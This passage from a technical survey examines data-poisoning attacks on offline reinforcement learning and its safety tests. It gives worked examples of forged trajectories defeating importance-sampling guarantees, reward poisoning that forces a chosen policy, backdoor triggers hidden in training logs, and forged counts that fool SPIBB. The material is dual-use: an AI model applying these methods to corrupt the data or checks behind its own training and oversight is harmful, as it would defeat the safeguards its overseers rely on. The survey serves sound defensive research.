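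On clean two-meal data at these settings, the heavier trimming would give an estimate of about 0.50 for the policy worth 0.79, and the lighter trimming about 0.53. The estimates are close because the loss depends little on the formula. Days with two high doses provide much of the evidence for the new policy but make up only 4% of the log, so if 3% of the log may be false, most of those days could be forged.

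Trimming the lower end also raises the estimate, because it drops the worst outcomes. A safety test has to guard only against overestimates, so it needs to trim only the top, as deleting the k largest terms does.

### What it costs not to know the contamination rate

All these methods need k or η as an input, and no analysis of the log alone can supply it. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, work out what a statistician loses by not knowing it. They study the average of data with a normal distribution, some of which come from an unknown source. If the statistician knows η, the best possible confidence interval has a width of the order of 1/√n + η. If the statistician knows only that η is at most 5%, the width is of the order of

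1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/η))

The first term remains even when the data are clean. Halving it requires raising the sample size to the fourth power, for example from 1,500 observations to about five trillion.

A small amount of contamination can make data look as if they had a different average. Luo and Gao construct false data to mix with normal data centred slightly away from zero. When the false data make up 5% of the mixture, it is almost indistinguishable from clean normal data centred at zero. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the match is exact, so the confidence interval never shrinks below a certain width, even with unlimited clean data, and the statistician can do no better than assume the full 5% contamination throughout.

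Importance-weighted returns don't follow either distribution, so these rates don't carry over directly. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) covers a case closer to a safety test. Suppose each return is either 0 or 1, all the weights are 1, and 10% of the recorded returns are 1. The policy may succeed 10% of the time, or it may never succeed and an attacker may have added all the successes. If the statistician can't rule out 10% contamination, the interval must contain both 0 and 0.1, however long the log is.

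In the same example, an attacker who can only add records can dilute failures but not erase them. If 5% of the recorded returns are failures and at most 10% of the log is forged, the true failure rate is at most 5% / 0.9, or 5.6%, apart from sampling error. Forged successes therefore have little effect on a policy's measured failure rate when no importance weights multiply them. This protection disappears if the attacker can also delete or replace records. Luo and Gao show that, for normally distributed data, a confidence interval that allows for an unknown rate of such changes can't shrink as the log grows.

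Not knowing the contamination rate η makes almost no difference if the user can be sure it is below about 1/√n. Assuming that value gives a confidence interval whose width is of the best possible order. For 1,500 records, 1/√n corresponds to about 39 forgeries. The number that cancels the Hoeffding margin, 49, also grows with √n, so the safety test breaks at about the same scale at which the contamination rate starts to matter.

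*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several averages at once, as a test with several safety constraints might need. When the rate is unknown, the best intervals are wide and very slow to compute, at least for a broad class of algorithms that work from approximate averages over the data. This is unlikely to be a problem for a clinic with three or four constraints, because it can test each one separately and divide δ among them.

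### Checking the log for forgeries

Forged trajectories can look like rare genuine ones, so a user who deletes every unusual trajectory also deletes the evidence about actions πb seldom takes. The user can still check whether the data contain more unusual trajectories than expected under πb.

Importance weights from untampered data average 1 in any environment. In the two-meal example, 49 forgeries among 1,549 days raise the average weight to 1.25, nearly six standard errors too high. To bring it back to 1, the attacker would have to add about 520 more false days with two low doses, which a count of how often each pair of doses occurs would reveal. The check is easy to run, but it requires the true probabilities under πb, not estimates from the same log.

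The check can't detect the attack on WIS in long episodes. A log of 1,500 trajectories there contains, on average, one or two with a weight of 1,024, so a third would not look unusual, and one forged trajectory is enough to get the grid's bad policy approved. The check also can't detect an attack that changes the outcomes but leaves the actions alone. If days with two high doses really had a return of 0.2, rewriting the 60 or so in the log to show a return of 1 would add 0.288 to the estimate, slightly more than the whole margin.

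### Verified test data

Comparing records with a source the attacker can't reach, such as the memory of the patient's own pump, also deals with altered outcomes and gives the user a defensible value for k. If the user checks about 90 randomly chosen records out of 1,549 and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 49 are forged. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 10 are forged takes about 390 checks, and a 95% chance of catching a single forgery requires checking 95% of the log. The user must add the check's error probability to δ.

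Checking the records with the largest weights first is more efficient. In the two-meal example, these are the days with two high doses, about 4% of an honest log. Once the user has verified them, an unverified day can have a weight of at most 1.5, and 49 forgeries can add only 0.047 to the estimate instead of 0.285. In the ten-step example, the user has to verify only the few trajectories with nonzero weight. This is probably the most useful precaution for a test that uses WIS.

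The user can also keep the test data separate from the start, in storage that nobody can edit, and use the rest for candidate selection. This works only if the protected part is large enough for the test. In the two-meal example, the average bound for the better policy reaches the pass mark only after about 2,100 verified days under the old policy. Days recorded under the new policy need no importance weights, so 27 would be enough, but on those days a patient would be following a policy that has not yet passed the test.

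A short, closely supervised trial may still be reasonable after a policy passes the test on the log. The meta-review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper suggested telling readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's safety requirements. The published version says that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

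## Poisoning the data from which the policy is learned

Suppose nobody can edit the test data, but an attacker can write to the data used for candidate selection. The attacker can then influence which policy reaches the safety test, but the safety guarantee still holds. The policy πe is fixed before the test runs, and the test data are a sample from πb that played no part in choosing πe. Ozisik and Thomas require that a safety test pass each policy worse than πb with probability at most δ, and this limit also covers a policy that an attacker picked.

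### What clean test data protect against

The chance of returning a worse policy is the chance that the search proposes one, times the chance that it then passes the safety test. If a search on unpoisoned data proposes a worse policy once in ten runs and δ is 0.05, the algorithm returns a worse policy in at most 0.5% of runs. An attacker who makes every candidate worse can raise this limit to 5%, which is the risk the user accepted when setting δ. If the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, the actual rate is probably much lower, as it was in the grid and diabetes experiments.

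The attack therefore mostly wastes the user's effort, because the safety test keeps rejecting bad candidate policies and the behavior policy πb stays in use. A user who blames the rejections on too little data and collects more gains nothing if the attacker can poison the new data too.

The argument also requires that the attacker can't read the test data. Suppose πb gives each patient one of two doses with equal probability. One dose succeeds in 60% of cases and the other in 40%, so J(πb) is 0.5. An attacker who has read the 1,500 test records steers the search towards a policy that repeats the recorded dose for the test patients who did well, switches the dose for those who did badly, and gives everyone else the worse dose. The successes then have a weight of 2 and the failures a weight of 0, so the IS average is about 1 and the lower bound about 0.94, although the policy's true value is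 0.4. Only a very flexible policy could single out individual patients, but a neural network might be flexible enough if there are enough measurements per patient.

Most users don't have separately protected test data, because the algorithm splits a single log. If the split is random, four fifths of the forgeries in the log end up in the test data. With 1,875 honest trajectories, 1,500 of them in the test data, an attacker who adds about 68 forgeries (3.5% of the log) has a 95% chance of getting at least 49 into the test data. If a single forgery is enough, as in the WIS experiments, adding two gives a 96% chance that at least one ends up there.

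The other 14 or so forgeries end up in the candidate-selection data, where they can raise i*. In the two-meal example, πe gives a high dose with probability 0.6, and i* is 9. If forged days with two high doses and perfect outcomes lead the search to a policy that always gives high doses, the ratio at each meal is 1/0.2 = 5 and i* is 25. For policies with the same values as the two grid policies, this increase in i* means that an attacker needs about 35 forgeries instead of 97 to defeat a WIS test with 1,500 honest trajectories.

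If the test data are clean and the test uses IS, raising i* to 25 works against the attacker, because it widens the margin for 1,500 trajectories to 0.79.

### Choosing the learned policy by changing rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can make a simple learner adopt any policy the attacker chooses by changing only the recorded rewards. The learner has a finite set of states and actions. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting and each reward by averaging, then calculates the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker knows the data and the learner's algorithm.

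Let r⁰ be the true rewards in the log, r the false ones and π† the attacker's target policy. The attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ₚ subject to

R̂(s, a) = average of the false rewards recorded for action a in state s

q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) q(s′, π†(s′)), summed over the next states s′

q(s, π†(s)) ≥ q(s, a) + ξ for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

The cost ‖r − r⁰‖ₚ is the sum of the absolute changes for p = 1, the square root of the sum of their squares for p = 2, and the largest absolute change for p = ∞. The last line is the margin condition, which makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ξ > 0. Without a margin, the problem may have no solution, because an attacker could always lower the cost by moving slightly closer to a tie. All the constraints are linear and the cost is convex, so standard software finds the lowest-cost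 attack.

A solution always exists if the log contains every action in every state at least once. To prove this, Ma and colleagues give every target action the value ξ and every other action the value 0, which satisfies the margin condition. The rewards that produce these values are (1 − γ)ξ for target actions and −γξ for the rest. Every state then has value ξ under π†, so the next state contributes γξ wherever an action leads. A target action therefore has value (1 − γ)ξ + γξ = ξ, and any other action has value −γξ + γξ = 0.

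This construction can be expensive because it overwrites every reward, but Ma and colleagues also bound the cost of the cheapest attack. In each state, take the value of the best alternative on the clean data, subtract the value of the target action, and add ξ. Let Δ be the largest result over all states, or 0 if none is positive. With T records in the log and at least n_min records for every pair of a state and an action,

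½ (1 − γ) Δ n_min^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½ (1 + γ) Δ T^(1/p)

The upper bound comes from raising the value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowering all the others by Δ/2, which never changes a reward by more than ½(1 + γ)Δ. The lower bound holds because at least one value has to move by Δ/2, which requires changing some average reward by at least ½(1 − γ)Δ. At γ = 0.9, the constants in the two bounds alone differ by a factor of 19.

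If the mix of records stays the same, the total change needed to shift the average rewards by a given amount grows in proportion to the log's length. The number of forgeries needed to cancel the safety test's Hoeffding margin grows only with the square root of that length. More data therefore protect this learner better than they protect the safety test, except where an action is rare. If an action appears only five times in a state, the attacker can misrepresent it by changing those five rewards, however long the log is.

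Ma and colleagues illustrate the attack with two states, A and B. In each state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the log has one record of each action in each state. The attacker wants the agent to always move, with a margin of 1.

| Record | True reward | False reward | Value on clean data | Value on poisoned data |
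|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| A, move to B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B, move to A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The attack changes four rewards by 1 each, so its cost for p = 2 is √4 = 2. Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. With a tiny margin, the attacker would need to change each reward by only slightly more than 0.5, at a cost just above 1.

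The size of a change to the rewards is a poor predictor of its effect. Ma and colleagues compare the attack with reward shaping, which changes rewards to speed up learning without affecting which policy is best. Shaping the same log lowers all four rewards by 1. This change also has a size of 2, but the agent still chooses to stay.

They also tried the attack on two larger grids and a simulated vehicle:

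| Problem | Effect of the attack | Size of the true rewards (p = 2) | Cost (p = 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with penalty cells | Agent takes a shorter route through cells that cost 10 each | 21.61 | 2.64 | 12% |
| Grid with two goals | Agent goes to the farther goal | 11.09 | 0.38 | 3.4% |
| Vehicle | Vehicle stops about one unit from its proper destination | 112.94 | 0.73 | 0.6% |

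The grid logs have one record for each state-action pair. With 100 identical records of each, both the cost and the size of the true rewards would be ten times larger, so their ratio would stay the same.

An attacker who minimises the total change (p = 1) can concentrate it on a few records. In the first grid, changing one reward was enough. The attack adds 3.27 to the reward for one action at the goal, where the agent stays forever and should receive nothing more. The agent can then collect this reward repeatedly, so it crosses the penalty cells to reach the goal sooner. A log that ends each episode at the goal would have no such record to alter. The attack on the vehicle, which changed 10 of 400 rewards, is harder to dismiss because all ten altered rewards are possible under the rules of the problem.

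The vehicle's learner fits a linear model of the motion and a quadratic cost, which always gives a linear control rule. The attacker can therefore make it learn only linear rules that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

A safety test protects against all of these attacks if the test data are clean. In the two-state problem, the returns in clean test data show that moving earns nothing, so "always move" fails the test. But if the attacker swaps the rewards throughout the log, the returns in the test data are false too, and the bad policy can pass without forged trajectories or large importance weights.

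### When reward poisoning cannot work

Most learners used on large problems don't keep a separate value for each state and action. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Markov decision processes, which describe each pair of state and action by d features. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. Changing the reward for one action therefore changes the learner's estimates for every action with similar features.

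Suppose a learner chooses among doses of 0, 1 and 2 units and assumes that the reward is a straight-line function of the dose. The middle dose's estimated reward is then always the average of the other two, so no false rewards can make the learner strictly prefer it, although an attacker could easily make the learner prefer the highest dose. If the learner estimated each dose's reward separately, the attacker could make it prefer the middle dose just by lowering the rewards recorded for the other two.

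The drawback of this robustness is that the learner could not discover that the middle dose is best, even if it were. Adding the square of the dose as a feature would let the learner discover this, but would also make the attack possible.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for whether an attack is possible. The attacker looks for false reward weights that give π† the largest margin ξ* over all other actions in every state π† can reach. The reward for each target action must stay the same, and the weights must stay within a fixed size. An attack is possible if and only if ξ* is positive. For the middle dose, ξ* is 0, so no attack is possible.

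Their learner collects its own data over T episodes instead of learning from a fixed batch, and the attacker alters rewards as they arrive. An attack succeeds only if the total alteration grows more slowly than T while the learner follows π† in almost every episode. The target action's reward must therefore stay the same, so that the attacker can stop altering rewards once the learner follows π†. An attacker who edits a finished log does so only once and does not need to leave that reward unchanged. The restriction to linear rewards still applies, because a batch learner with the same features will not adopt the target policy either if no reward weights make it the best one.

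Ma and colleagues' guarantee that an attack exists therefore depends on the attacker being able to change the reward for each state and action separately and by any amount. Limiting the size of the changes can be enough to prevent the attack. In the two-state problem, the four changes have to add up to more than 2, so the attacker can't make the agent always move if no reward can change by more than 0.4.

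Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on more realistic problems, using three simulated control tasks with features learned by a neural network. For each task, they gathered 100 environments that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacks achieved their goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable environments and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

The test could classify the same task as vulnerable or robust depending on the features the network learned, so the paper gives no guarantee about the original task. A user who retrains the network would have to run the test again. The test also considers one target policy at a time, so a "robust" result does not rule out attacks with a different harmful target policy.

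### Why crude poison fails against conservative learners

Ma and colleagues' learner treats its estimates as correct. But most deep offline learners are conservative, or pessimistic, meaning that they avoid actions the log doesn't support. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log, BCQ restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the log, and IQL never evaluates actions that aren't in the log.

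This caution protects against unintentional estimation errors and also blocks simple attacks. If an attacker pairs a highly unusual action with a huge reward, CQL treats the action as unsupported and lowers its value. If the attacker reverses some rewards at random, the learner still chooses among recorded actions, most of which came from a reasonable policy.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this caution to predict what a learner will do without knowing which algorithm it runs. They assume it will find nearly the best policy among those the log covers, so the attacker only has to change how those policies rank. The attack identifies good and bad policies that the log covers, then lowers the rewards for actions similar to those the good policies take and raises the rewards for actions similar to those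 the bad policies take.

The tests used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. In the table, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. TD3+BC is a learning algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions.

| Log | Learner | Clean | 30% of rewards reversed at random | Xu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium and expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 |
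| Hopper, medium and expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheetah, replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
| Walker, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| Walker, replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 |
| Hopper, replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 |

Over the six logs, the attack reduced the total score by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversal. But random reversal did more damage on the last log, and an attack adapted from online learning did more damage to the cheetah's replay score, reducing it to 1.7.

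These attacks also made large changes to the rewards. The attacker could make as much total change as it takes to reverse the sign of 30% of the rewards. Reversing a reward changes it by twice its size, so this limit was about 60% of the total size of all the rewards. Ma and colleagues' concentrated attacks used between 0.3% and 3%. Their attacker knew the algorithm and faced a learner without any caution, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that misleading a conservative learner through rewards alone takes much larger changes.

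Xu and colleagues' attacker still needs the full dataset. On logged data from the hopper task, the learning algorithm AWAC did much better under the attack than three others.

### Spending the changes where they matter

Qiu and colleagues divide the changes among the records according to each record's influence. To a first approximation, this influence is proportional to the record's temporal difference error, the gap between the learner's value estimate and the one implied by the recorded reward and next state. If the sum of the squared changes is limited, the attacker does the most damage by making each change proportional to the record's error. For two records with errors of 3 and 1, this does about 12% more damage than two equal changes.

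Besides CQL, they attacked IQL, BCQ and BEAR, another learner that keeps its policy close to the data. In the setting where the attack did the most harm, BCQ's score on the walking robot fell from 2,984 to 522 and BEAR's from 2,763 to 411, while IQL's fell only from 1,779 to 1,197. Across all seven settings, IQL lost between 14% and 33% of its score, and CQL lost between 28% and 82%.

The results for IQL don't fit the theory very well. When every altered record had the same limit, choosing the records with the largest errors did less harm in three of the seven settings than choosing records at random. The error may be a poorer guide to influence for a learner like IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions. The abstract says that the changes evade statistical and spectral defences, but the paper reports no experiment on detection.

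### Hidden triggers

Backdoor attacks keep the bad behaviour hidden until a trigger appears. In *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang et al., 2022), the attacker needs only the dataset. The attacker trains a deliberately bad policy on it to find harmful actions, then alters some records so that states containing the trigger are paired with a harmful action and a high reward. In a driving task, the trigger can be a white square covering 1% of the camera image.

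Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the records in the datasets for three robot tasks and one driving task, then trained nine offline reinforcement learning algorithms on the altered datasets. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, or 5% of an episode, performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps reduced performance more than spreading the 20 steps over the episode.

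Training the poisoned policies further on clean data hardly helped. Their performance under the trigger rose by 8.1% at best and fell slightly in one task. Two common methods for finding poisoned records had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 in the four tasks. A score of 1 means that a method finds every poisoned record without a false alarm.

*CS-GBA* aims to do the same with half as many altered records. It alters records with large temporal difference errors. Its trigger is a combination of measurements that are individually normal but rarely occur together, and its harmful actions stay close to recorded ones. Both are meant to look familiar, because conservative learners penalise unfamiliar data. The table compares the two attacks on CQL, using the results reported in *CS-GBA*.

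| Robot | Attack | Records altered | Score without trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | *BAFFLE* | 10% | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,234 | 3,345 |
| Walker | *CS-GBA* | 5% | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| Cheetah | *BAFFLE* | 10% | 4,695 | 2,944 | 3,814 | 4,338 |
| Cheetah | *CS-GBA* | 5% | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
| Hopper | *BAFFLE* | 10% | 951 | 29 | 286 | 1,020 |
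| Hopper | *CS-GBA* | 5% | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |

The walker recovers well from isolated triggers, losing only 8% of its score under *CS-GBA* when one appears every 20 steps. But five triggered steps in a row reduce the score to 1,973, perhaps because the walker falls over. An attacker who can show the trigger only for an instant would therefore lower the score much less than in the first column of triggered scores.

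On the hopper, *BAFFLE* halved the score from its normal level of about 2,000 even without a trigger, so an ordinary performance check would have exposed it. *CS-GBA* had the same problem when it altered 10% of the records, with the hopper's score dropping to 937 without a trigger. The need to stay hidden can thus limit how much of the data an attacker alters. Against BCQ on the hopper, *BAFFLE* did slightly more harm than the newer *CS-GBA* when the trigger lasted 10 or 20 steps in a row.

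### What a safety test would change

None of these six works on policy poisoning, reward attacks and backdoors evaluated a learner that uses a high-confidence safety test. How well such a test would work depends on the attack.

Clean test data protect against attacks that lower a policy's ordinary performance below that of πb, but offer almost no protection against backdoors. The test estimates J(πe) in the environment that produced the log, and if the trigger never occurs there, the poisoned policy may perform as well as the test indicates. The guarantee then holds for that environment, but the attacker later changes the environment by introducing the trigger. Even if the trigger occurred in one in a hundred logged episodes, a walker that scores 452 in those episodes and 3,430 in the rest would lose less than 1% of its average score. With 1,500 trajectories, the Hoeffding margin is at least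 three times as large as that loss.

If the poisoned records also reach the test data, they can help the policy pass the safety test. They pair high rewards with actions that πb would seldom take but the poisoned policy has learned to take, so large importance weights multiply those rewards, as in a forged trajectory.

Adding an importance-sampling test to these experiments would also be difficult. Gong and colleagues' figures imply episodes of about 400 steps, so even if the largest ratio at each step were only 1.1, i* would be about 4 × 10^16 and no candidate would pass a Hoeffding test. TD3+BC's policy also takes exactly one action in each state. When actions are continuous, the log almost never contains that exact action, so nearly every weight is zero.

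The published damage figures compare the poisoned policy with the one the same algorithm learns from clean data, while a safety test compares it with πb. An attack can therefore destroy most of the improvement the clean data would have supported and still leave a policy that is slightly better than πb and may pass a correct safety test.

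## Safety guarantees that do not use a held-out test

When episodes are long, an importance-sampling test rejects almost every policy, good or bad. Safe policy improvement methods avoid the test by constraining learning so that the new policy differs from the behaviour policy πb only where the logged data provide enough evidence. To deceive such a method, an attacker has to forge evidence about particular actions rather than whole trajectories with large importance weights.

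### Minimising regret over plausible models

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate the environment's transition probabilities by counting and then consider every environment close to that estimate. If the log contains N(s, a) records of action a in state s, the true probabilities of the next state may differ from the estimated ones by a total of at most

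e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is in this plausible set. The method then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise over π: the minimum, over plausible environments M, of J_M(π) − J_M(πb)

πb itself scores 0 here, so the best score is never negative. If the plausible set contains the true environment, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than πb.

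This comparison evaluates both policies in the same environment, so it is less strict than testing each one separately. In one of the paper's examples, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at a well-understood first step, and both then go through an uncertain step worth either +10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (+10) rejects an obvious improvement. When both policies are compared in the same environment, the new policy earns 1 more whether the uncertain step is worth +10 or −10.

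Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues also offer an approximation that assumes the estimated transitions for the baseline policy's actions have no error.

### How SPIBB decides when to copy the baseline

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a simpler rule. Its algorithm, SPIBB, calls a state-action pair uncertain if the pair appears in the log fewer than N∧ times, where N∧ is a set threshold. For uncertain pairs, the new policy copies πb's probabilities exactly. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

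With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least J(πb) − ζ, where

ζ = [ 4 V_max / (1 − γ) ] × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

V_max is the largest possible return, and the estimated improvement is the new policy's gain over πb in the environment estimated from the log.

This bound is far too loose to be useful in practice. Laroche and colleagues test SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. At δ = 0.05, ignoring any estimated improvement, limiting the loss to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every state-action pair that the policy may change. Another formula in the paper, for learning without copying, requires a quarter as many. The experiments used thresholds (N∧) of about 5 to 20. At N∧ = 20, the SPIBB bound allows a loss of 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. *Safe Policy Improvement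 Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) also found that such bounds need "huge amounts of data" to become useful.

SPIBB nevertheless did well on clean data. Over 100,000 simulated logs on the grid, the worst 1% of its policies performed at least as well as the baseline on average, except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. The importance-sampling algorithm of Thomas and colleagues was nearly as safe but improved less. Its best setting in this comparison was δ = 0.9, which allows up to a 90% chance of doing worse than the baseline.

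*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a later variant that replaces the threshold with a limit that lets the policy change more where uncertainty is lower. Scholl and colleagues showed that its safety proof fails even without an attacker. The proof assumes that uncertainty grows by no more than a fixed factor from one step to the next. But if a state leads to n states with equal probability, each has about 1/n as many records and therefore √n times the uncertainty. They repaired the algorithm and proved the new version safe.

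### Forging enough records to be trusted

SPIBB treats the number of records as a measure of knowledge, and an attacker can raise that number. Suppose a log holds 1,000 patients who each received one dose. The standard dose succeeded in 597 of 995 cases, or 60%. Five patients received an alternative dose that really works 20% of the time, and it succeeded once. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB keeps giving the alternative to 0.5% of patients. An attacker then adds 15 records in which the alternative succeeded:

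| | Clean log | With 15 forged records |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the alternative dose | 5 | 20 |
| Its estimated success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Patients who get it under the new policy | 0.5% | 100% |
| True success rate of the new policy | 59.8% | 20% |

The forged records make up 1.5% of the log. The attacker would have needed only 6 against a learner with no threshold, so SPIBB's threshold helps somewhat. Raising N∧ to 100 forces the attacker to forge 95 records, but an honest user then needs about 20,000 patients before SPIBB will consider the alternative. In a log of that size, the attacker needs 101 forged records, or 0.5% of the log.

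Poisoning breaks the step of the proof that puts the true environment in the plausible set. Petrik and colleagues and Laroche and colleagues rely on a concentration inequality which assumes that all N(s, a) recorded outcomes come from the true transition probabilities. In the 25-state grid, suppose an action always leaves the agent where it is and has five genuine records. To push the true environment out of the set at δ = 0.05, an attacker needs to add 17 records that show the action leading to the goal. At δ = 0.001, the attacker needs 19.

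The forgeries also improve the reported bound, because they increase the estimated improvement that the formula subtracts from ζ.

These errors do not multiply over an episode the way importance weights do. But a false record of a transition to a high-value state raises the estimated value of every state from which the agent can reach the recorded action, so a few false records can change the policy in many states.

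Exact repeats are rare in problems with continuous states, so Laroche and colleagues count similar records instead. In their helicopter simulation, a record of the same action at distance d adds 1 − d to the count, or 0 if d is greater than 1. Ten forged records at one point therefore add at least 8 to that action's count in every state within a distance of 0.2. In the worst 10% of runs, SPIBB began to improve on the baseline at a threshold of about 8.

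The attacker may not need to reach the threshold if the analyst has to estimate the baseline policy πb from the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies learning with an estimated baseline, and Simão (2023) proves guarantees for this setting in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with dialogue systems, drug trials and crop management as examples. Suppose the log has three genuine records from a rare state, and an attacker adds ten that show a harmful action there. The estimated baseline now takes that action 77% of the time. Every count is below the threshold of 20, so SPIBB copies the estimated baseline there.

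### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested SPIBB on poisoned data. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked for such a test of both SPIBB and the method of Petrik and colleagues. The reviewer guessed that such algorithms "are not robust at all" and that a counterexample would be easy to construct. The dosing example supports the guess that a counterexample is easy to construct, but "not robust at all" is too strong for SPIBB, because its threshold makes the attack harder.

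Constrained offline learners are another untested group. These algorithms maximise reward while keeping a separately recorded safety cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. Research on attacks against them has mostly assumed that the attacker has other kinds of access. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor that makes a policy exceed its cost budget when a trigger appears, but their attacker trains the model and hands it to the user. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker alters what a trained controller observes.

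Falsifying the recorded costs looks easy by comparison. Suppose a log includes 200 uses of a risky but profitable action, 40 of which caused an accident. If the budget allows accidents in 5% of decisions and the alternative action is harmless, the learner can take the risky action up to a quarter of the time. An attacker who erases 30 of the accidents lowers the action's apparent accident rate to 5%, so the learner can take it every time, causing accidents in 20% of decisions. Checking the rewards would not reveal the attack, because they are all genuine.

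### Learners that behave well with wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence against the reviewer's pessimism. They replaced every reward in a log with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward, then trained agents on the altered logs using five offline learning algorithms. They trained about 16,000 agents across simulated robots and manipulation tasks. On several logs, the agents with wrong rewards clearly outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained with the true rewards. A hopping robot trained this way also stayed upright for longer.

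The explanation depends on both the learner's pessimism and how people collect data. In effect, a pessimistic learner maximises the recorded reward subject to staying within the data for the whole episode. In the hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing after a fall. Staying within the data therefore means staying upright, whatever the rewards are.

Li and colleagues call the condition on the log "positive data bias". The data are positively biased if every policy that stays within them and does nearly as well as possible under the false reward is also close to optimal under the true reward. The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner then finds a nearly optimal policy. If the log also covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within it, the learned policy will very probably visit only safe states.

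The protection disappears without this bias. The cheetah robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, and agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. Agents also did worse on replay logs, which mix many policies and so offer many ways to stay within the data. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, whose reward attack caused its two largest falls in score on replay logs. Results also varied by learning algorithm. With wrong rewards, CQL failed on almost all the walker logs, while ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms with provable pessimism, did much better.

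### How an attacker can change the coverage

The theorem of Li and colleagues allows false rewards but requires genuine states, actions and next states. An attacker who can add transitions can add dangerous states to the log, for example by inventing records of a robot carrying on after a fall. Falling then no longer takes the robot outside the data. Accurate rewards could still steer the learner away from falling, but the attacker also chooses the rewards in the forged records.

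In their safety experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a recorded safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. These learners mostly matched specialised safe learners, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. An attacker who sets the recorded cost of a dangerous transition to zero would get it past this filter.

Attackers can also remove coverage. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The attack groups similar state-action pairs, finds the rarest sequences of behaviour in a log, and shifts their states and actions by up to 5% so that they resemble common sequences. Altering 1% of the data reduced scores by an average of 83% across four learners and four tasks. CQL's score on the walker task fell from 3,132 to 438.

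Altering 1% of the data reduced CQL's performance more in these experiments than corrupting 30% did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Even the score for plain imitation of the hopper data fell from 3,450 to 384 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, although 99% of the examples were intact. Lost coverage probably doesn't fully explain the damage, because deleting the rare sequences did less harm than disguising them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the altered records also distort the common patterns they join.

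### Forged calibration data in conformal policy control

The method of Prinster and colleagues caps the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action at β. To choose β, it tries increasingly larger values and estimates the loss for each by reweighting the losses in calibration data collected under the safe policy. It stops before the estimated loss, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, exceeds the user's limit.

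The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which in the basic method means that the calibration cases and the next case would be equally probable in any order. The weights correct for the change of policy, whose probabilities are known, as long as the environment responds to each action as it did before. They cannot correct for false outcomes. Suppose the user allows violations in 5% of cases and the calibration data are as follows:

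| Action | Safe policy | Proposed policy | Weight | Cases | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
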